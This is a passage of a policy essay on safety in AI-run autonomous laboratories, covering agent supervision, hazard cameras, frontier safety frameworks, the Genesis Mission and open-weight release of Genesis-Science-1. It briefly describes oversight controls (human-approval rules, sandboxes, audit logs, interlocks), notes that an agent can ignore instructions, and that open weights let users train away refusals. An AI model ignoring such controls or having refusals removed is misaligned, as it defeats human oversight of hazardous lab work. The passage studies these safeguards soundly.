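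The early tests show why people still need to supervise. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers explained that the fault was physical. In a test with a laser, Claude adjusted the beam, watched the result through a camera and wrote a fixed script that could repeat the alignment. *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the software company noze, says that the agent's job in all four published pilots was to produce a script that ran without it. A fixed script is safer because a person can inspect and test it before using it on valuable equipment, but it is less useful for open-ended research, where the agent has to decide what to do as results arrive.

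GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports advice to add this sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a sensible default, and human approval adds little delay to experiments as slow as furnace runs. But an agent can misread or ignore an instruction, whereas a lock that keeps a hot furnace door shut doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

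Cameras can provide another layer of protection. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to look for hazards in a laboratory with three mobile robots and warn staff. The system scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at deciding what to do. If the first figure means it misses 12% of hazards, and a separate set of sensors misses 10%, the two together would miss about 1.2%, provided their failures are unrelated. In practice the failures may be related, since smoke could block a camera and confuse other sensors at the same time.

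Existing standards cover parts of the problem. SiLA 2, an older standard for laboratory automation, lets devices exchange commands and data, and ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots. Neither covers when an AI agent may choose a new reaction. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* calls for safeguards against everything from near-misses to catastrophic failures. A good way to start would be to follow aviation, where airlines and regulators learn from the near-misses that pilots report. Autonomous laboratories could learn in the same way from a shared record of what the agent requested, what the machine did and who approved it. Anthropic plans to publish findings from its preview along with guidance on safe use, which could form the basis of a common standard.

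### What domain labs publish about safety

General labs publish quite a lot about dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Most of these policies describe levels of ability that would require stronger protections. OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* to not deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

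Developers also publish reports on individual models. Anthropic (2026) summarises each model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, and links to a longer document called a system card. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that most frontier developers document their tests for chemical and biological misuse, which lets outsiders examine the methods. They compared three of the most detailed reports with a proposed reporting standard to see what developers include and omit.

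In December 2026, one web search for a safety framework, model card or description of safeguards from Periodic returned only one page about the company, the investors' profile by Maini. A similar search for a Lila framework returned job adverts. One search per company could easily miss a document, and either company may share test results privately. METR's list of 12 doesn't include Periodic, Lila or CuspAI, but it doesn't cover everything AI companies publish, so it shows little about CuspAI in particular.

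Lila Sciences' job adverts are mildly encouraging. The company wants a researcher who knows about dual-use risks, export controls and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and who can lead the "buildout of Lila's point-of-view" on such risks. In another advert, it asks for experience with safety evaluations of AI models in scientific fields. The company evidently takes the subject seriously enough to hire for it, but the wording suggests that its approach was still at an early stage.

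A domain lab can't simply adopt the lighter rules that METR suggests for developers behind the frontier. Under METR's template for these developers, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a company can consider its model safe from catastrophic risk if the model is behind the general frontier of, for example, early 2024, scores well below the models of that time on tests of dangerous abilities, and is not "specially trained on chemical or biological data". Lila's models would fail the last condition almost by definition. Periodic Neon might fail it too, and its trillion-parameter base model is probably much more capable than the models of early 2024.

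A model that fails these conditions may still be harmless, but its developer needs to test it instead of assuming so because the company is small. Periodic could do this for far less than the training cost, and could publish the result without revealing its furnace records, by reporting how much Neon's specialised training changed its score on questions about hazardous chemistry. A change close to zero would be useful and reassuring.

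### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI agents, robotic laboratories and foundation models for particular fields. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

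The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories and an unusual amount of data. AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that an X-ray laser at SLAC, a national laboratory in California, will produce up to 40 terabytes a second. At that rate, it would take 12.5 minutes to match the 30 petabytes that the Rubin Observatory, a new telescope, will collect in ten years. But the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its value for training. Most of these readings have no question or correct answer attached, and a few thousand well-labelled experiments could teach a language model more than a petabyte of detector output. The department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* describes awards for a shared science cloud, a model consortium and "AI-ready data sets", which are meant to partly address this problem.

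The Genesis Mission had selected 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*, reports that Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that Anthropic and Google also contributed. These are mostly the companies' own products, so the $2.4 billion figure probably overstates what the commitments cost them. The department also required large teams to have a private partner when applying for one $293 million funding round.

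This makes the mission a possible route from scientific data to general AI progress. National laboratories could show OpenAI and Anthropic which scientific tasks their models fail at, even if the companies never receive the underlying data. How much more the companies can learn depends on the terms of each agreement.

### Who may train on public data

Anyone can already train a private model on openly published data such as Open Molecules 2025, as long as they follow its licence. AlphaFold shows the benefit, because a company turned public protein structures into a tool that researchers worldwide now use. But taxpayers may pay for the data and then again for access to the resulting model.

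Using non-public federal data is more complicated because the Genesis order requires standard agreements for using data and sharing models, and clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use. Outside partners must pass vetting and comply with cybersecurity, classification, privacy and export-control rules. The order says partnerships should "maximize public benefit", but it doesn't require a company to release a model it trains on federal data.

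A reasonable compromise would be to let companies keep such a model private for a few years if they give public researchers affordable access and report how much the federal data improved it. These reports would also help show whether laboratory data is useful to general models. Companies might refuse if the reports revealed too much about their methods, and the government would have to decide whether their participation was worth the secrecy.

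### Genesis-Science-1 and open release

The mission's first model that anyone can download will be Genesis-Science-1, which the American company Arcee AI is building with the national laboratories. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model with roughly a trillion parameters, which the company promises to release "later this year". A news search in early December found no report of the model's release.

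In *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee AI explains how it divides the work with government scientists. Arcee pays for or obtains the computing power and trains the model. The scientists choose realistic tasks, supply data that has passed a release review, and judge the results. The model will train in "workbenches" that recreate unfinished research, with ageing code, conflicting logs and failed runs. Periodic's founders say papers leave out this kind of record, although much of the material in the workbenches comes from computing rather than physical experiments.

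The model won't have blanket access to the Department of Energy's systems. Approved tools will run in a sandbox isolated from other systems, and the software will record every prompt, tool call and code change. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. Outside contributors keep ownership of their material and set terms for its use. The department reviews each offer for scientific fit, rights, readiness for evaluation and technical compatibility before making a final selection.

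Arcee plans to release the model's parameters, a technical report and some of the workbenches. Outsiders could then run, test and retrain the model, but they couldn't reproduce it from scratch without all the training data. Domain labs would gain an American base model about the size of Kimi K2. General labs could also train on the public workbenches, so this project may pass scientific training material to general AI more directly than any private domain lab has.

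The case for openness is strongest for institutions that need control over their models. A national laboratory may want to keep one version for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it without sending sensitive data to a supplier. Old results are hard to reproduce if a company has withdrawn the model that produced them. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Reflection AI, another supplier to the laboratories: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." That is an exaggeration, since Claude, a closed model, has designed proteins that bound to their targets, but closed models do make it harder to check how a result was produced. Openness also lets independent researchers look for dangerous abilities that the developer missed.

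The case for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall a downloaded model, and its developer can't see what users ask, close an abuser's account or stop someone from training away its refusals. Arcee AI acknowledges that open weights don't replace permissions, audit logs and other controls, and that the institution using the model has to enforce them. A national laboratory can enforce these controls, but a malicious person with a copy at home has no reason to.

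The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare the model with. Supporters of release can argue that strong Chinese models are already available, so only the additional help from Genesis-Science-1 matters. Critics can reply that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a large risk even if no single release looks unacceptable. Testing the model against both the best existing open model and a fixed danger level would address both arguments. If Genesis-Science-1 is mainly better at repairing old simulation code, releasing it seems well worthwhile. If it gives much better help with hazardous synthesis, the department could release the workbenches and offer the model only to approved users.

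The data needs to be reviewed before training and the model afterwards, because models sometimes memorise and repeat their training material. A contributor's terms of use give little protection once a confidential result is in a file that anyone can copy.

### Defence customers and disclosure

Defence work gives laboratories good reasons to keep some information secret. The Genesis platform's full name is the American Science and Security Platform, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists national security among its aims. Los Alamos and Sandia, which both work on nuclear weapons, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). Early work at Radical AI, a private company, is on alloys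 for hypersonic flight.

A defence customer may forbid a company from publishing what a material does, how to make it or which experiments failed. Outside evaluators may need security clearances to test the model. Secrecy also makes AI progress harder to forecast, because a domain lab's best evidence that its data improves models could come from a project it isn't allowed to discuss. But defence contracts often require strong protection against theft, which benefits everyone if the model is dangerous.

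A company could keep an alloy's recipe secret and still report how many accidents its laboratory had, whether outsiders tested its models and who approves hazardous experiments. The Genesis order requires an annual report to the president on the platform's abilities, users, discoveries and partnerships. That report could also have covered safety, but the order doesn't list accidents or attempted misuse among the topics, and it doesn't require the government to publish the report.
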